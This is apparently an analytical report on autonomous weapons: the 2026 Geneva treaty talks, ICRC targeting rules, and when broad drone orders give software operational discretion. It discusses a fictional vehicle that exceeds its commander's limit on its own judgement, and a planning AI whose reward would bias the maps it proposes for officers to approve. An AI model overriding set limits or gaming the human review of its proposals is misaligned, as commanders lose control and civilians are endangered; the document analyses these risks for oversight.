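Singapore's objection to live control is a good reason not to require a person to approve every shot. Drones under heavy jamming would also usually have to end their mission if they needed that approval. But the objection is weak against limits set in advance. An air-defence crew can fix the arc of sky, the types of incoming object and the hours of operation before any threat appears, and none of these limits slows the response. Singapore did not ask to drop the measures on scope.

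### Why others want binding rules

Supporters of a treaty mostly agree that existing law applies. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch told reporters in March 2026 that some states see an accountability gap because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. At the September session, Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

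Recording a commander's limits would help with this, because investigators could check whether a strike fell outside them. But an army can get this benefit without a treaty by ordering its own staff to keep such records.

Austria's argument depends on common rules. Austria fears that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. The American directive, for example, requires a weapon to stay within an intended time and area, but it covers only American forces, and a new administration can change it. Another government may call a week-long search by thousands of drones "appropriate" without explaining why.

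In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were among the convention's 128 parties, all of which must agree to any decision.

### The Red Cross's two rules

The ICRC thought the draft was good enough to begin negotiations but too weak to serve as a treaty. In August 2026, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed two more rules, both about targets.

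Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC argues for such a ban because software may attack wounded or surrendering soldiers, police forces may adopt the weapons for use outside war, and armed groups may acquire or modify them.

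Paragraph 36(b) bis would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC says earlier versions contained this restriction and cites clause III.7.E of the December draft, although that clause reads only "military objects".

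The rules would have very different effects on the missions described so far.

| Order | Ban on targeting people | Military objectives by nature only |
|---|---|---|
| Any self-propelled howitzer | Allowed | Allowed |
| The most valuable military vehicle (Sweden) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any lorry carrying troops | Allowed | Prohibited |
| A propane tank at a petrol station (Zaporizhzhia) | Allowed | Prohibited |
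| Anything found in the area (Bakhmut) | Prohibited if the profile includes people, as it seems to have | Prohibited |

These rules would restrict commanders a lot. Much of an attacking force on the Ukrainian front may be on foot, and drones without a link to an operator would not be allowed to attack those soldiers. The ICRC responds that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

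Neither rule protects everyone. The ban on targeting people depends on what the weapon looks for, not who is close to it, so the howitzer's crew or a family in the farmhouse next to the gun may still be killed. The ICRC therefore also wanted to keep the limits on area, time and number of engagements.

Both rules would be easier to check than a limit on area. An inspector could check a captured drone's software for "person" or "lorry" among the classes it was set to attack, much as Ukrainian experts did with the Russian drones. The inspector could not tell from the drone whether a 20-square-kilometre zone had been reasonable that day.

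### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the two timetables proposed. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

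On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, 98 backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Under the consensus rule, however, a single objection could still block agreement.

The most detailed account of what happened next is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Magnus Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, the key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. During the night it shrank to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

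At about two in the morning, the draft text was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the second phrase is almost identical to one in the convention's full title. Delegates heard in the corridors that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

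Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from both countries. The evidence about the final hours points more strongly to Russia. Løvold names only Russia as refusing the last compromise, and Bot Mutiny, which relays The Guardian, also attributes the collapse to Russian objections. In Løvold's account, the United States contributed mainly by weakening the text earlier.

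Under the decision, the talks continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). The group works by consensus, so a government that opposes a binding limit on area or number of engagements can block it there, or later, when the parties meet to adopt the result.

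Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules outside the convention. Russia has called work in other forums counterproductive, and Britain considers the convention uniquely suited to advancing the work and grounding it in the law of armed conflict. Governments have gone outside the convention before, to negotiate the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Both bans bind the countries that joined them, but the United States and Russia have joined neither.

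## Does choosing new targets turn a bounded weapon into one with operational discretion?

Under the text governments adopted in Geneva in September 2026, drones that may attack any howitzer they find count as an autonomous weapon. That does not settle whether they also have operational discretion, which is the freedom to decide which targets to attack, where and when, across many engagements in pursuit of a mission's aim. One view is that they gain it as soon as they can add targets. On other views, they gain it earlier or later, or there is no single point at which they gain it.

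Four orders a commander might give the same 12 drones show where the answers differ. The figures for the district order are invented. Ground crews would have to rearm and replace the drones during the week.

| Order | Targets | Area | Time | Maximum engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List order | Six named howitzers | 20 sq km | 40 minutes | 6 |
| Class order | Any howitzer | 20 sq km | 40 minutes | 6 |
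| District order | Any military vehicle | 1,000 sq km | A week | 100 |
| Campaign order | Whatever will "weaken the enemy's artillery" | Zones chosen by the software | Until recalled | None set |

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, hold that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a moral or legal sense. On that view, a drone group's "discretion" is whatever the people who gave the order left open, which can include the target, the place, the time or the limits themselves.

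### When the machine can add a target

The case for drawing the line here is that no person has judged the new targets the drones choose. Under the list order, staff have looked at each of the six guns and at what stands next to it. But the class order also lets the drones attack another howitzer that may drive into the zone after launch and stop beside an occupied farmhouse. Nobody has seen the gun and the farmhouse together, so nobody has weighed the family's lives against the value of destroying the gun.

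Richard Moyes had this kind of judgement in mind when he coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with him, recounts its history in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Moyes applied the phrase to individual attacks and wanted the people responsible to have "adequate contextual information". He also stressed that permissible targets are hard to program in advance, because context affects whether an attack is permissible. Lundgren and Wood likewise find it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a machine to find the target, even if a person then tracks it.

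The best objection comes from Roff herself. She argues that human control over weapons has always consisted of rules, authorization and delegation. Nobody can physically control an arrow or a shell in flight, and she rejects the idea that a person must push a button for every engagement. A commander who approves howitzers as targets in a small zone for 40 minutes has delegated a task within limits, as commanders routinely do.

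Naming a gun doesn't guarantee that anyone has judged the strike either. Staff may have examined gun 4 when it stood alone, but a family could be sheltering beside it by the 30th minute. The list order still has an advantage because somebody has seen the gun in at least one set of surroundings. But the lack of a human judgement about each strike shows only that the drones select targets. A tank gunner who picks which of nine enemy tanks to shoot also selects targets, but isn't running the operation.

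### When the commander approves a class

The weapon may instead gain operational discretion before launch, when the commander signs the order. A commander who approves "any howitzer" has already given up the choice of which gun to attack, and the software only uses that permission when it attacks one that wasn't identified before launch. If so, investigators of a bad strike would look first at the order, not the drone's log.

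A large zone can have the same effect as a class of targets. Suppose the commander lists six named howitzers but gives the drones a week to search the whole district for them. The software can't add a target, so the previous argument doesn't count against the order. Yet by the end of the week, the staff's information about each gun's surroundings would be days old.

American drone strikes show that people can give up this judgement without using autonomous weapons. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) describes how the United States first targeted known, high-value individuals, then added "signature strikes" on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern of militant activity, even if nobody knew who they were. Bell, a US Army colonel, treats this as a significant delegation of authority to data analysis, although the drones were not fully autonomous. The order reported near Bakhmut was also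 broad from the start, so the software did not have to widen it.

This answer relies on the wording of an order, which is a poor guide to how much the order leaves open. If the zone contains one howitzer and another could not arrive by road in time, "any howitzer" leaves the software no choice of target. By contrast, a list of 200 named vehicles with a cap of six attacks leaves it 82 billion possible sets of six, though people have at least examined all 200. There is also no agreed size at which a zone becomes large.

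### When the system sets its own limits

A third view is that a machine choosing which gun to strike only carries out somebody else's plan, and that it starts to plan for itself when it chooses where to fight, what matters most or what the mission is for. Roff notes that US doctrine distinguishes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorized orders, from negative control, which prevents unauthorized use. The list, class and district orders all allow negative control, because anyone can check whether a strike fell inside the limits. The campaign order rules out so little that the software could move from howitzers to ammunition lorries, then to the bridge the lorries cross, and each strike would arguably weaken the enemy's artillery.

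In 2017 Britain's defence ministry set a similar threshold for autonomy, defining autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It has since replaced that wording. Lundgren and Wood complain that the definition was so strict that Britain could say it had no such weapons.

Some researchers want machines to work at this level. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending mission command to them. Under mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose of a mission and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. In their fictional example, a driverless vehicle is evacuating a wounded soldier, and the commander wants to be told about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey, along with a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, the detour adds 7%, and the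 vehicle's message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour at once because the commander's intent was to save the soldier, and the commander approves it afterwards.

That is a sensible result for an ambulance, but in an armed drone group the same approach would let the software weigh the edge of the zone or the end of the 40 minutes against the value of destroying a gun. Approval afterwards would not help anyone killed outside the zone. So a system can exceed its limits without redrawing them if its designers let the aim override them. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines as it does between people.

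The district order is the strongest case against drawing the line this late. People have fixed its area, duration, target types and cap, and the software changes none of them. But the software could use its first 50 strikes on army fuel lorries and halt a brigade, or destroy only the air defences along one road. Either would change the course of the fighting in a way no officer had planned.

Defenders of the late line might reply that the software would then be setting priorities, which they already count as crossing the line. By that standard the class order would cross it too, because software has to prioritize whenever there are more targets than permitted attacks, as with nine howitzers and a cap of six.

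### A product with no natural step

There may be no clear point at which a bounded weapon becomes one with operational discretion. Wood and colleagues observe that early autonomous weapons were fairly simple and constrained, while AI makes more "open-ended, and lengthy deployments" possible. Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a sliding scale. If operational discretion is also a matter of degree, a rough measure of it is the product of the area, the time, the breadth of permitted targets and the maximum number of engagements.

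Compared with the class order, the district order covers 50 times the area for 252 times as long and allows about 17 times as many attacks. If "any military vehicle" covers ten types instead of one, the product of area, duration, attacks and target types is about 2.1 million times as large. The commander could have reached the district order through a series of small extensions, none of which looked like a change in the kind of weapon.

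The larger area alone makes mistakes much more likely. At the density used earlier, the district would hold 15,000 cars, tractors and other objects. Looking at each one once would produce 300 false matches at the earlier 2% rate. That is three times the cap on attacks, and a week of traffic would add more.

The product is a crude measure, though. Counting types of target makes the district order ten times as broad as the class order. Counting vehicles makes it about 56 times as broad, with nine howitzers in the zone and perhaps 500 military vehicles in the district, but part of that increase comes from the larger area, which the formula already includes. The product is also the same for a desert and a town.

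A gradual scale can still give commanders limits to enforce, just as roads have speed limits even though there is no natural step between safe and dangerous driving. Bell proposes similar controls for weapons, which become stricter as people supervise the machine less closely. He also argues from the history of landmines that autonomous weapons need strict limits on time and area.

The campaign order is harder to reconcile with the gradual view. Its product cannot be calculated before launch, because the software has not yet chosen the area, the targets or the number of attacks. A commander can calculate the district order's product, however large, and refuse the order. Letting the software set the limits is therefore a difference in kind, even if everything before it is a matter of degree.

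### Where the four answers agree

| Where the answer puts the step | List order | Class order | District order | Campaign order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine can add targets | Bounded | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion |
| A class replaces a list, or the zone is large | Bounded | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion |
| The system sets zones, priorities or the aim | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded | Discretion |
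| No step, only a growing product | Very little | Little | A great deal | No calculable limit |

According to all four, the list order is bounded and the campaign order grants operational discretion. They disagree about the class order. Three find substantial discretion in the district order. The fourth does not, but this makes it hard to explain why a week of unplanned strikes should count as carrying out a plan.

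Choosing new targets does not seem to be enough by itself to give a weapon operational discretion. Under the class order, the software picks which guns to attack, but only within a zone that staff can examine, during the next 40 minutes, and for at most six attacks. The district order lets it choose which vehicles to attack, where and when, across 100 engagements. That fits the definition of operational discretion, even though the software never changes a limit. The shift therefore happens somewhere between the two orders, and it results more from the scale of the permission than from the ability to choose new targets.

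A person gives all four orders, so saying that people remain in charge does little to distinguish them. A Navy SEAL working on the Pentagon's orchestrator software, quoted by Newsroom America, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", which could be true even if the operator sent the campaign order.

### Aegis programmes and Carey's maps

Commanders might keep a large operation bounded by dividing it into small pieces with different limits. The drones would then switch limits as they moved from one piece to the next, without a new order.

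The US Navy already does something similar with Aegis, the system that defends its warships against missiles and aircraft. As Michael Carey explains in his Lieber Institute article, the ship's commander selects a programme that sets how much the system may do by itself against each kind of expected threat, instead of approving every interception. Carey regards this choice as a real act of human judgement because the commander makes it deliberately, at human speed, and leaves a record.

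He doesn't think programmes alone would work for attack drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew for one system, whereas a drone may cross an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight. A programme that suits the village would waste most of the drone's abilities over the empty ground, and nobody can switch programmes by radio if jamming has cut the link.

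Carey's maps get round this by giving each cell an autonomy ceiling and an expiry time, so that a drone changes programme by itself when it crosses a line or its clock reaches a set time. Under these ceilings, a drone certified to a high enough standard could still select targets without a person, even in a cell with a hospital.

Because the commander approves every cell before launch, these changes stay within the authorization. In principle, Carey's maps could turn the district order into many class orders, each small enough to judge. But if staff divided the district into 20-square-kilometre zones and renewed each one every 40 minutes, they would have to give 12,600 approvals a week, or one every 48 seconds. They could use longer windows over empty ground, but only where they had good reason to think it would stay empty.

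Carey also cites a proposal by David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The commander would give numerical weights to the considerations in the law of war, and the machine would look for the best balance among them. Responsibility would then lie with "the commander who set the weights".

Weights are easier to get wrong than limits. Suppose that destroying a howitzer scores 50 points, each civilian likely to die subtracts 10, and the software attacks whenever the total is above zero. It will attack the howitzer even if four civilians are likely to die. For a target worth 200 points, it will attack even if 19 are likely to die, which the commander may never have intended. A fixed rule, such as no attack with civilians within 50 metres, applies however valuable the target is.

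### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, models her "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The control directive would record a commander's decisions for a period when the machines are out of contact or acting too fast for people to follow.

The directive would describe the system and the terrain and weather it can handle. It would also set out the authorized missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Before signing, the commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulations would slow fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. Once deployed, the system would compare what its sensors detect with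 the baseline data and scenarios in the directive, and give the commander a record when contact resumed.

Devitt argues only that an autonomous weapon should have such a directive if its use is justified, not that any particular weapon is justified. Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase, "meaningful human command", for giving a machine authority within a commander's broad intent, but Devitt wants more of the options and decision paths worked out beforehand, because a machine can't interpret a loose order as a human subordinate would.

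What a drone does at the limit of its permission matters for both proposals. The vehicle in the evacuation story went beyond its limit when the link failed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) suggests the reverse for robots, drones and other physical AI systems. Hardware would enforce limits derived from a legal document, and a machine without a connection would lose its authority when it reached them. Under Carey's similar rule, a drone drops to its most restrictive mode when a window expires. This is the safer design for weapons, though it will let some guns escape.

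### When the map is out of date

An expiry time limits how long a mistake can last, but only if the clock starts early enough. Suppose a surveillance drone photographs a cell at 09:00, staff approve it at 09:30, and a 40-minute window opens at 09:45. When the window closes at 10:25, the picture is 85 minutes old. Staff could avoid this by counting the picture's permitted age from the last observation instead of from approval or launch.

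Devitt's comparison with a baseline could detect a change before the window ends, which an expiry time can't do. If the directive assumes an average of four civilian vehicles in 40 minutes, the commander could tell the software to stop attacking once it counts more than eight. If vehicles arrive at random, ordinary traffic would needlessly end only about 2% of missions, while a convoy of 20 cars would trigger the stop. Refugees on foot would not trigger it unless the directive also covered them.

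The check also relies on sensors that may be wrong. Devitt gives the example of a system that is 95% confident it has found an enemy truck when fog is making it mistake all vehicles for trucks. If it labels civilian cars as military trucks, it will attack them and leave them out of its civilian count. A separate sensor for the baseline check would reduce this risk.

Devitt acknowledges that her medical model has a weakness. She reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. She replies that people can limit a machine to the few functions they can plan for, and that it won't change its mind. That is reassuring about the machine, but many of the medical plans failed because circumstances changed or weren't foreseen. She also cites the battle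 of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Unlike soldiers, who can abandon a bad plan, drones following a directive can at best stop.

Both proposals therefore suit the class order better than the district order. Planners can work through most of what might happen in 40 minutes to a few guns in open country, but nobody could list all the events they would have to plan for over a week in a district.

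### Pressure to make the zones larger

Militaries loosen their limits when a war goes badly. Bell recalls that German submarines at first had to stop and search merchant ships and see to the crew's safety before sinking them. In February 1915 Germany abandoned these precautions and declared a war zone around Britain and Ireland, where its submarines sank Allied merchant ships without warning. It limited the attacks for a time after the sinking of the *Lusitania* killed over 1,100 civilians, then resumed them in 1917. Between the wars the United States supported rules against such attacks, but its submarines did not follow them when fighting Japan.

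Carey's scheme would at least leave evidence of this kind of pressure. "Every boundary has an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry," he writes, so investigators could see who enlarged a zone and when. That might make an officer hesitate, but it doesn't prevent the enlargement. The officer could also give the drones the same freedom by reclassifying the cell from medium to low risk, which would leave the zone unchanged on the map.

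People prepare advance control directives slowly and with advice, which gives some protection against the pressure of the moment. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious and later ones to draw on a library of earlier work. But staff who don't want to repeat a slow process every week have a reason to write a directive that covers a whole district, or to reuse one from a place with fewer civilians.

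Small enlargements are the hardest to resist. If staff enlarge a 20-square-kilometre zone by a fifth each day, it covers more than 200 square kilometres after 13 days, though no single day's change looks dramatic. Instead of reviewing each enlargement, a higher headquarters could cap the daily total of zone area multiplied by hours open. The original zone uses about 13 square-kilometre-hours, so a daily allowance of 200 would permit 15 such zones. Anything beyond that would need approval from someone who isn't under the same pressure to destroy the guns. A similar cap should cover cells that staff have moved to a lower risk class.

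### When software drafts the map

Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time, and writes that "machine-drafted overlays should be welcomed" once it does. People would still decide which cells to approve and which programmes to allow. He argues that these decisions, unlike approvals of single strikes, can be made large enough for a person to review with care.

His own criticism of strike approvals is a good test of this. He writes that an operator who accepts a machine's targets within seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Suppose software divides the district into 1,000 cells of one square kilometre and redraws them every hour. An officer who reviews them all has 3.6 seconds for each. With cells of 20 square kilometres, the officer has 72 seconds for each, but one cell may contain both a gun battery and a hospital.

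It would help to let software lower a cell's autonomy ceiling without a person's approval but require approval for any increase, since a wrong reduction usually means only a missed target. If increases came up for approval in 5% of the 1,000 cells each hour, the officer would have 72 seconds for each of the 50 decisions, unless cells were merged. The officer would also need to see the evidence, such as the time of the last picture and any people in it. Devitt argues that commanders who receive only partial information to suit someone's agenda can't be morally responsible for what they approve.

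It also matters which software draws the map. If engineers reward the drones' planner for destroying artillery and then let it propose the zones, the reward favors rating cells with many guns as low-risk. An officer who approves its proposals every few seconds has in effect given the campaign order. The December draft in Geneva might have allowed this, because it required only "human intervention" before significant changes to mission parameters.

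A separate program that estimates only the danger to civilians would remove that incentive. Armies could then test whether human reviewers catch mistakes by adding deliberate errors to draft maps in exercises, such as marking a known hospital as empty ground. If officers approve most of those cells, the software is choosing the zones even though an officer signs the map.
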